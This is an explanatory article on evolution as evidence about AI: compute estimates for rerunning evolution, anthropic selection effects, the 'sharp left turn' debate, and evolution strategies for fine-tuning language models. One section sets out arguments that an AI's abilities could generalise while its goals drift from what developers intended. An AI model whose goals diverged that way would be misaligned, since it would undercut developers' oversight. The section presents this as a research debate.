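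Because natural selection is an inefficient search, its slow progress is little evidence of how hard intelligence is to build. This removes one reason for thinking that AI must take a very long time, but it does not show that AI is easy. The argument from existence is stronger the worse selection is, because if a weak optimiser found intelligence, good designs are probably not very rare. But if recombination lets a large population gain thousands of bits per generation, as in MacKay's model, selection may have succeeded because it was powerful, and its success is weaker evidence of what engineers can do.

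### How much computation evolution used

An engineer with no better idea could try to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast that computer would have to be. They counted only nervous systems and left out the evolution of cells, since a computer runs on electricity and needs no metabolism.

Earth has about 10^19 insects. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 neurons in total, which Shulman and Bostrom raised to 10^25 to include other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

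Simulating a neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model and 1.2 million with one that reproduces its electrical behaviour realistically. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units might need only one operation per neuron per second.

To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run it a billion times faster than it happened. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, although multiplying their lowest figures gives 10^34. The fastest computer at the time performed 10^16 operations per second. If speeds kept rising tenfold every 6.7 years, as they recently had, they would reach about 10^31 after a century.

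Total operations are easier to compare than speeds because the total does not depend on how long the run lasts. The table applies the two kinds of neuron model that need the least computation to three periods of animal thought.

| Neurons simulated | 1 operation per neuron per second | 1,000 operations per neuron per second |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for 30 years | 10^20 | 10^23 |
| All human ancestors since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^35 |
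| All animals for a billion years | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^44 |

The middle row assumes that the population was ten million throughout, so it is probably too high.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy made a similar estimate in a report on when AI might transform the world. She multiplied about 10^16 seconds of evolution since the first neurons by about 10^25 operations per second to get about 10^41 operations. This "evolution anchor" required the most computation of the report's six biological comparisons. She treated it as an upper estimate and expected the true requirement to be many orders of magnitude lower.

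Nuño Sempere objected that the figure leaves out the animals' surroundings, which evolution already had but a programmer would have to simulate. Simulating them down to the last molecule would be infeasible, but Shulman and Bostrom thought that simple artificial worlds designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews such criticisms and proposes an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

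The larger uncertainty is how much less computation an engineer would need by searching more cleverly than evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom said the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they had no good way to choose between these. They doubted it would be enough to make a rerun of evolution practical. The calculation therefore gives a very high upper bound on the computation needed, and little indication of how far below it the true requirement lies.

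### Compared with the largest training runs

The largest AI training run that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 200 trillion times less than the evolution anchor and about 400,000 times less than even the lower figure for human ancestors alone, but 5,000 times the higher figure for one human brain over 30 years.

The leading systems of 2026 write complex software and prove new mathematical results, although people still set their goals and check much of their work. If such systems count as generally intelligent, engineers have built general intelligence with about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's estimate for evolution. That saving would be within the range Shulman and Bostrom considered possible. Anyone who thinks these systems still lack something essential can reply that nobody knows how much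 computation the missing part will take.

The comparison also favours AI systems because they learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote, so they start with the results of human thinking, which evolution did not have. The figure for training computation also leaves out the earlier experiments that taught engineers how to design the system. The low figure shows that engineers who can draw on human knowledge can get very far with much less computation than evolution used, but not how much computation it would take to produce intelligence from nothing.

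### Whether Earth was lucky

The evolution anchor is an upper bound only if a rerun of evolution would probably succeed. If intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a million, a programmer should expect to simulate a million planets, which raises the computation required from 10^41 operations to 10^47.

We cannot infer how likely intelligence is to evolve from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one universe in which most planets with life produce intelligence and another in which only one in 10^1000 does. In both universes, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. It could undermine every version of the evolutionary argument, including the simple argument from existence.

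Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom explain the main positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up knowing all this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.

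Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number cancels this advantage, making the two equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where intelligence is common contains far more observers like us. In the example above, it favours the easy universe by a factor of about 10^1000, which would overwhelm any biological evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to settling a factual question almost without looking at the facts. The assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as that idea has a nonzero prior probability.

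The self-sampling assumption leaves the two universes equally likely if the group consists of evolved intelligent beings, since every such being finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. Evidence then has to come from facts that intelligent observers need not have found. Echolocation is one example, because people could have evolved without bats. If it were equally likely beforehand that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth would make the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

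### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Intelligent animals outside the human line also provide this kind of evidence. Moravec stressed that octopuses and crows became intelligent independently of mammals. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food, without being trained to do so.

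Such cases make it unlikely that the path from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals required extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the steps before and after. Shulman, in a set of slides, lists three explanations that fit the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, it may be hard to reach even from the level of a crow or chimpanzee, or the common ancestor may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

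An unusually lucky ancestor is hard to rule out. Eyes evolved in many lines of animals, for instance, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that later made intelligence possible. A crow's brain may also work in a way that cannot scale up, just as a chess program can beat any person without being a good starting point for general intelligence.

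The fact that only one species reached the human level is weak evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. People have driven many other species extinct, including all the other hominids, and occupy the niche that another tool-using species might have filled. The first intelligent species on any planet might usually do the same.

Intelligence also appeared late in the period during which Earth can support life. About 80% of that period has passed, since the brightening Sun will boil away the oceans in a little over a billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this timing suggests intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should match the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early in Earth's history. It is therefore probably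 much longer, and most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

Carter's reasoning also limits the number of very unlikely steps on the way to intelligence. Suppose evolution had to complete n steps in order, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of finishing them all within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Of the planets where all the steps succeed, the share that finish within the first 80% of the available time is therefore 0.8^n. This is 51% for three steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for 20. We would be surprisingly early if there had been dozens of such steps.

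The limit applies to the number of steps, not to their difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson compared the problem to picking several locks within an hour. If you hear only about the people who succeeded, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both seem to take a fraction of an hour. A single step could therefore have been hard enough to make Earth unique.

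The same model makes it unlikely that two very hard steps occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. With seven steps spread over more than four billion years, the chance that the last two fell within six million years of each other is below 1%. But the model assumes that a step that has not happened yet is equally likely to happen at any time. It therefore can't be used to detect a dead end, such as an early type of nervous system that spreads everywhere and can never develop into a human one. If most planets ended up with that type, intelligence would be rare, but the timing of the steps on planets like ours would not show it.

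Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary argument still holds after accounting for the selection effect, with strong support under the self-indication assumption and moderate support otherwise. The evidence is strongest for the period between the first nervous systems and clever animals. It is much weaker for the origin of life, complex cells and neurons, though engineers may not need to repeat those steps.

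### Natural selection as a model of training

Evolution is also an analogy for how AI systems learn. Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's connections to improve its results. In the analogy, training corresponds to natural selection and the trained network to a human brain.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, used the analogy in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) to explain why he expects what he calls a sharp left turn. People went to the Moon although selection had never favoured ancestors who were good at building rockets. Soares expects that an AI will similarly, and suddenly, become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them. He also expects its goals to stop matching those its developers intended, much as people invented contraception although selection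 had favoured those who left many descendants.

Yudkowsky expects abilities to generalise further than intended goals because reality corrects mistaken beliefs. An animal falls if it misjudges the distance to a branch. Nothing similar corrects a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden human advance had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn a lot during their lives, but nearly all of it disappears when they die. Human culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of the resulting knowledge survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

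This calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. If a generation of selection added 1,000 times as much information as an update, culture would be only about 100 times as fast as selection. That would still be a large advantage, consistent with the evidence that human genes changed little while technology changed enormously.

AI developers put most of their computation into training one large system, rather than running billions of short-lived learners and throwing away what each has learned. Pope adds that even where researchers have tried placing one learning process inside another, the inner one has received nowhere near a billion times more computation than the outer one. In one such method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later researchers removed nearly all of that inner computation and got about the same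 performance. Pope therefore thinks there is no large amount of wasted learning that a single discovery could suddenly make usable.

He still thinks AI could advance very fast, either because AI systems help improve AI or because they gather their own training data. But he expects these changes to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and thinks researchers can study them in advance with experiments on existing systems.

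In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that these routes closely resemble what happened to humans. He compares AI systems that improve AI to people who work out how to teach others, and systems that gather data to people who create teaching material for their children.

The human case is also less well understood than Pope's account implies. Crows pass on patterns of tool use too, so having culture does not by itself explain why human culture kept accumulating. Jan Kulveit, another critic, points out that researchers disagree on whether the decisive change was language, accurate imitation or a new kind of social group. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to rule out something similar in AI.

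Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, argues that Pope explains only how people share ideas, and that progress also requires choosing the better ideas and building on them indefinitely. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes thinks an AI with the same ability could go far beyond existing human knowledge, and that counting its experiments or training runs would not show how far it had gone. He thought publicly available systems at the time did not yet build on their own discoveries to any significant degree.

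Byrnes, however, does not defend the original analogy. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who sets up the first humans and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. This version depends on how long a system can learn without supervision, and developers can choose to supervise an AI much more closely than Ev supervised people.

In an exchange with Byrnes, Joel Burget argued that AI ability should grow gradually as long as it depends on computing power, because each improvement requires much more of it. His argument concerns only how fast a sharp left turn would be, and leaves open whether one will happen. He accepted that a major improvement in algorithms, or AI systems that improved themselves without humans, could undermine it.

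*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, written after Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the room for unsupervised learning "slack". Evolution gave human brains a lot of slack, because almost the only feedback on a lifetime of learning was the number of surviving children. An AI whose developers rate every answer has much less, while one that reasons at length before receiving any reward has more. Nobody has yet found a good way to measure slack, and a measurement might not settle the dispute. Pope's side thinks there is little slack and would worry if there were a lot, but Soares's side would not be reassured by a small amount, because it doubts that people could or would use the extra control.

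## Evolutionary search on computers

Programmers have imitated natural selection since the 1950s, mostly for engineering problems that are hard to solve from first principles. By the mid-1990s this work had become an academic field with its own journals and conferences, according to Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*. Some limits on natural selection also apply to these programs, but programmers can avoid others by changing the program's rules.

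### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually written as strings of ones and zeros. A string might encode the shape of an aerial or the order of stops on a delivery route. In the simplified version that Watkins analysed, the program repeats four steps:

1. Score every string, in his case by how closely it matches a target.
2. Keep the better half as parents.
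3. Build each child by taking every bit from a randomly chosen parent.
4. Flip each of the child's bits with a small probability.

In nature, selection requires some individuals to die or fail to breed. On a computer, most of the work is often in scoring the candidates, because testing one may take hours of simulation. Barton and Paixão, in *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?*, therefore measure the computation a search requires by the total number of candidates it evaluates.

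### Limits that still apply

A pass-or-fail test provides at most one bit of information, so picking one design from 2^100 equally likely ones takes at least 100 tests. If the better half of the candidates breeds, the general bound of Hledík and colleagues likewise limits the gain to one bit per candidate scored.

Most searches gain far less than this. If one design passes and all the others fail in the same way, a failure rules out only the design that failed, and the search takes about 2^99 tests on average. Barton and Paixão point out that the scores of tested candidates must carry some information about untested ones, or the program will do no better than random search. This is true of any search method.

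Strong selection also uses up diversity, as it does in animal breeding. Barton and Paixão calculated how to get the largest total improvement from a fixed number of evaluations, assuming no mutation and a score determined by very many genes with additive effects. If the population size stays constant, the best plan for 10,000 evaluations is to score about 121 candidates per generation for 82 generations and breed from the top 27%. The average score then rises by 57 times its initial standard deviation.

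Breeding from only the top 5% raises the first generation's gain from 1.2 to 2.1 standard deviations. But the same formula gives a total gain of only 25 standard deviations, because the six parents in each generation are soon close relatives whose children hardly differ.

The best population size and the total gain both grow with the square root of the number of evaluations, so 100 times as many evaluations give only ten times the gain. In simulations with 10,000 genes, the theory predicted the gain well for small populations but overestimated it for larger ones, which came close to the best possible genome. The theory also predicted the results of 50 generations of selection in maize, mice and fruit flies to within about 10–20%.

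Genetic algorithms can also have an error threshold. If the program mutates every child and doesn't recombine them, selection can maintain at most 693 bits at a mutation rate of one in a thousand, the same limit as in Watkins's fly-breeding model. His simulations of 500 strings confirmed that recombination lets selection maintain far more at such low rates. He concluded that a genetic algorithm may hold the most information when its strings are so long that mutation keeps the population from ever becoming uniform. A programmer who waits for all the candidates to become alike may therefore be using strings that are too short.

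A search can avoid losing its best string above the threshold by copying it unchanged into the next generation, but this doesn't make a high mutation rate useful. Suppose the best string has 10,000 bits, of which 90% are right, and produces children without recombination. At a mutation rate of one in 1,000 per bit, each child has about ten changes, about nine of them harmful, and only about one child in 800 is better than its parent. At a rate of one in 10,000, about one child in 25 is better than its parent.

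### Limits a programmer can avoid

A programmer can set the mutation rate and the generation time, which a species cannot choose. In the earlier example, a useful mutation took 768 generations to spread. At one generation per second, that would take about 13 minutes.

Extinction is not a danger in evolutionary search on a computer, because the program can make as many copies of even a bad candidate as the programmer wants, and can return to a version saved earlier. Haldane's worry that too many selective deaths would wipe out a species therefore has no direct equivalent, although every rejected candidate still uses up an evaluation.

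Barton and Paixão note that a programmer can change other rules, such as by keeping the fittest individuals forever or giving a child more than two parents. A program can also cross a fitness valley by keeping inferior designs for a while or by making several changes at once. Barton and Paixão add that most programs still use much the same processes as nature.

A program departs most from natural evolution when it uses information about the problem to choose which changes to try. Biological mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful.

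### Scores and gradients

Gradient descent chooses its changes using the gradient, which shows how much the score would rise or fall if each of a neural network's parameters (its adjustable connection strengths) increased slightly. Backpropagation calculates the whole gradient with about three times the computation needed to run the network once. For a network with a billion parameters, the gradient contains a billion numbers, whereas a score is a single number.

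Backpropagation requires a score that changes smoothly with the parameters. An evolution strategy needs only the score itself. Its steps, as Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, set them out, are:

1. Make N copies of the network and add small random numbers to all the parameters of each copy.
2. Score every copy.
3. Rescale the scores so that their average is zero and their standard deviation is one.
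4. Multiply each copy's random changes by its rescaled score, average the results, and move the original network a small distance in that direction.

The algorithm counts changes positively if they went with high scores and negatively if they went with low ones, so a parameter rises when increases in it tend to go with better scores. The algorithm then discards the copies and starts the next round from the adjusted original.

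The average of these random changes is an estimate of the gradient, and its error can be calculated. Suppose that the score is nearly a straight-line function of the parameters over short distances, and that the program tries each random change both forwards and backwards to measure the slope along it. Let g be the length of the true gradient and d the number of parameters. Each trial adds an error with variance 2g² along the gradient and g² in each of the other d − 1 directions. The average over N trials therefore has a squared error of

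(d + 1)g²/N,

which is the formula that Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give. The table shows the size of the error with 30 trials and the number of trials that would make the error as small as the gradient itself.

| Parameters | Error with 30 trials, as a multiple of the gradient | Trials needed for an error equal to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 1,001 |
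| 1 million | 183 | about 1 million |
| 1 billion | 5,800 | about 1 billion |

By this reckoning, an evolution strategy with 30 trials per step should be useless for a network with a billion parameters. But errors do no harm in directions that don't affect the score. Suppose the score curves downwards equally in k directions, including the direction of the gradient, and is flat in all the others. Moving further along the gradient raises the score, but the random error in the k curved directions lowers it. With the best step size, the gain per step is

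1/(1 + (k + 1)/N)

of what the exact gradient would give. With N = 30, progress is about 33 million times slower if all of a billion directions matter, but only 34 times slower if 1,000 do. The number of directions that matter is the problem's effective dimension, and it can be far smaller than the number of parameters.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a low effective dimension may explain why evolution strategies work on large language models, but they did not test this. Consistent with this idea, the parameter changes in most of their models closely resembled a random walk, even though the models had become much better at the task.

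*Hyper-ES* (2026) warns that such wandering can carry a model far from its starting point and make training unstable, and proposes searching only a small set of directions known to be useful. The size of the random changes also matters. When Kaya and Hashemi quadrupled it in two small models, the average score fell by 70% to 100%.

### Better parents from worse offspring

An evolution strategy can succeed where natural selection would fail. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that every altered copy of a language model can score worse than the original, round after round, while the original keeps improving. They attribute this to how random noise interacts with the curvature of the score.

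A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the random changes lower the score of each of 30 copies by about ten points, because they disturb thousands of parameters that were already well set. The slope typically adds or subtracts about one point. It adds about two for the best copy, which is still about eight points worse than the original. But the best copies still show which way the slope goes. Averaging the 30 sets of changes cancels most of the disturbance and reduces the loss to about a third of a point, while the movement along the slope gains about one point, so the new original is about two thirds of a point better than the old one.

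In nature, the next generation has to descend from individuals that lived, so if every offspring were less fit than its parents, fitness would fall. The adjusted network in an evolution strategy is an average that the program has never tested, so the method is closer to a rough form of gradient descent than to selection among individuals.

### Fine-tuning language models

Developers first train a large language model by gradient descent to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it for particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored highly.

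Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with an evolution strategy instead. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They used 200 training questions and tested 30 altered copies in each of 500 rounds, or 15,000 in all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 2,000 new questions. The third column shows the score of the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which had the same number of training evaluations.

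| Pretrained model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

If anything, the comparison favoured the rival methods, because the team tuned those methods' settings separately for each model but used the same settings for every run of the evolution strategy. However, the comparison covers only one kind of puzzle.

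The evolution strategy also beat only an estimated gradient, not an exact one. Backpropagation cannot compute a gradient from a right-or-wrong mark on a finished answer, so reinforcement learning has to estimate one from sampled answers, and that estimate is noisy too. Reinforcement learning adds randomness at every word or part of a word, whereas the evolution strategy adds it once, to the parameters. Qiu and colleagues think this makes the evolution strategy's estimate more reliable when a model is scored only at the end of a long answer.

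Testing many altered copies of a large model is slow because each copy has its own full set of random numbers. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made it faster by building each set of changes from two short lists of random numbers. For a block of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, 8,192 random numbers replace nearly 17 million. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that at this size the method increases the variance of the estimate by only about 0.1%.

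With this method, a pretrained RWKV-7 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. In that time, the evolution strategy generated more answers, about 630,000 compared with about 59,000 for GRPO, because it could run 1,024 at once and GRPO only 64. On Qwen models, the two methods performed about equally well.

Kaya and Hashemi sped the method up further by testing each random change in one direction instead of both, and using the average score of the other copies as the baseline. In the same 29 hours, a model with 14 billion parameters went through about 523 updates instead of 200, and scored 52.8% instead of 44.7% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. When the two versions used the same number of evaluations, they did about equally well in nearly all the tests, so the benefit came from fitting more updates into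 the time.

### Language models that propose the changes

In other systems, a language model takes the place of random mutation. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. AlphaEvolve gives earlier programs and their scores to Gemini language models, which suggest changes to the code. It then tests the new programs and keeps promising ones to build on in later rounds.

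AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method of comparable generality, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It typically needed thousands of suggestions, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, had used millions.

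Blind mutation could not work at this scale. If an improvement requires one particular line of 20 characters, and each character can be any of 90, random typing would produce the line about once in 10^39 attempts. A model trained on human code can generate plausible lines straight away. Selection still contributes, since the results were worse when the developers had the language model revise the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier successes.

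The method works only where a computer can score the results. This is possible for matrix multiplication but harder for a goal such as general intelligence, which has no agreed test.

### What the searches started from

All the fine-tuning experiments began with models that had already been trained by gradient descent. Qwen2.5 learned from up to 18 trillion words and parts of words. If each of the 15,000 copies that Qiu and colleagues tested answered all 200 questions, and each answer was marked right or wrong, the scores contained at most three million bits of information, or 375 kilobytes. Evolution may have trained the models to use abilities they already had, but it can't have supplied most of what they knew. AlphaEvolve also depends on language models that learned by gradient descent from human writing and code.

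Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. It had six layers and used only whole numbers, which makes ordinary gradient descent difficult. They tried populations from two to 1,048,576, and the larger ones did much better. The best run needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar size trained by simple gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. But the evolutionary run used about 180 times as much computing time. Both scores are also poor, since large language models need less than one bit per byte.

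In this experiment, an evolution strategy trained a small network from a random start. But people designed the network and wrote the text it learned from, so the result is weak evidence about whether evolution alone could design intelligence, or about how much less computation that would take than the evolution anchor.
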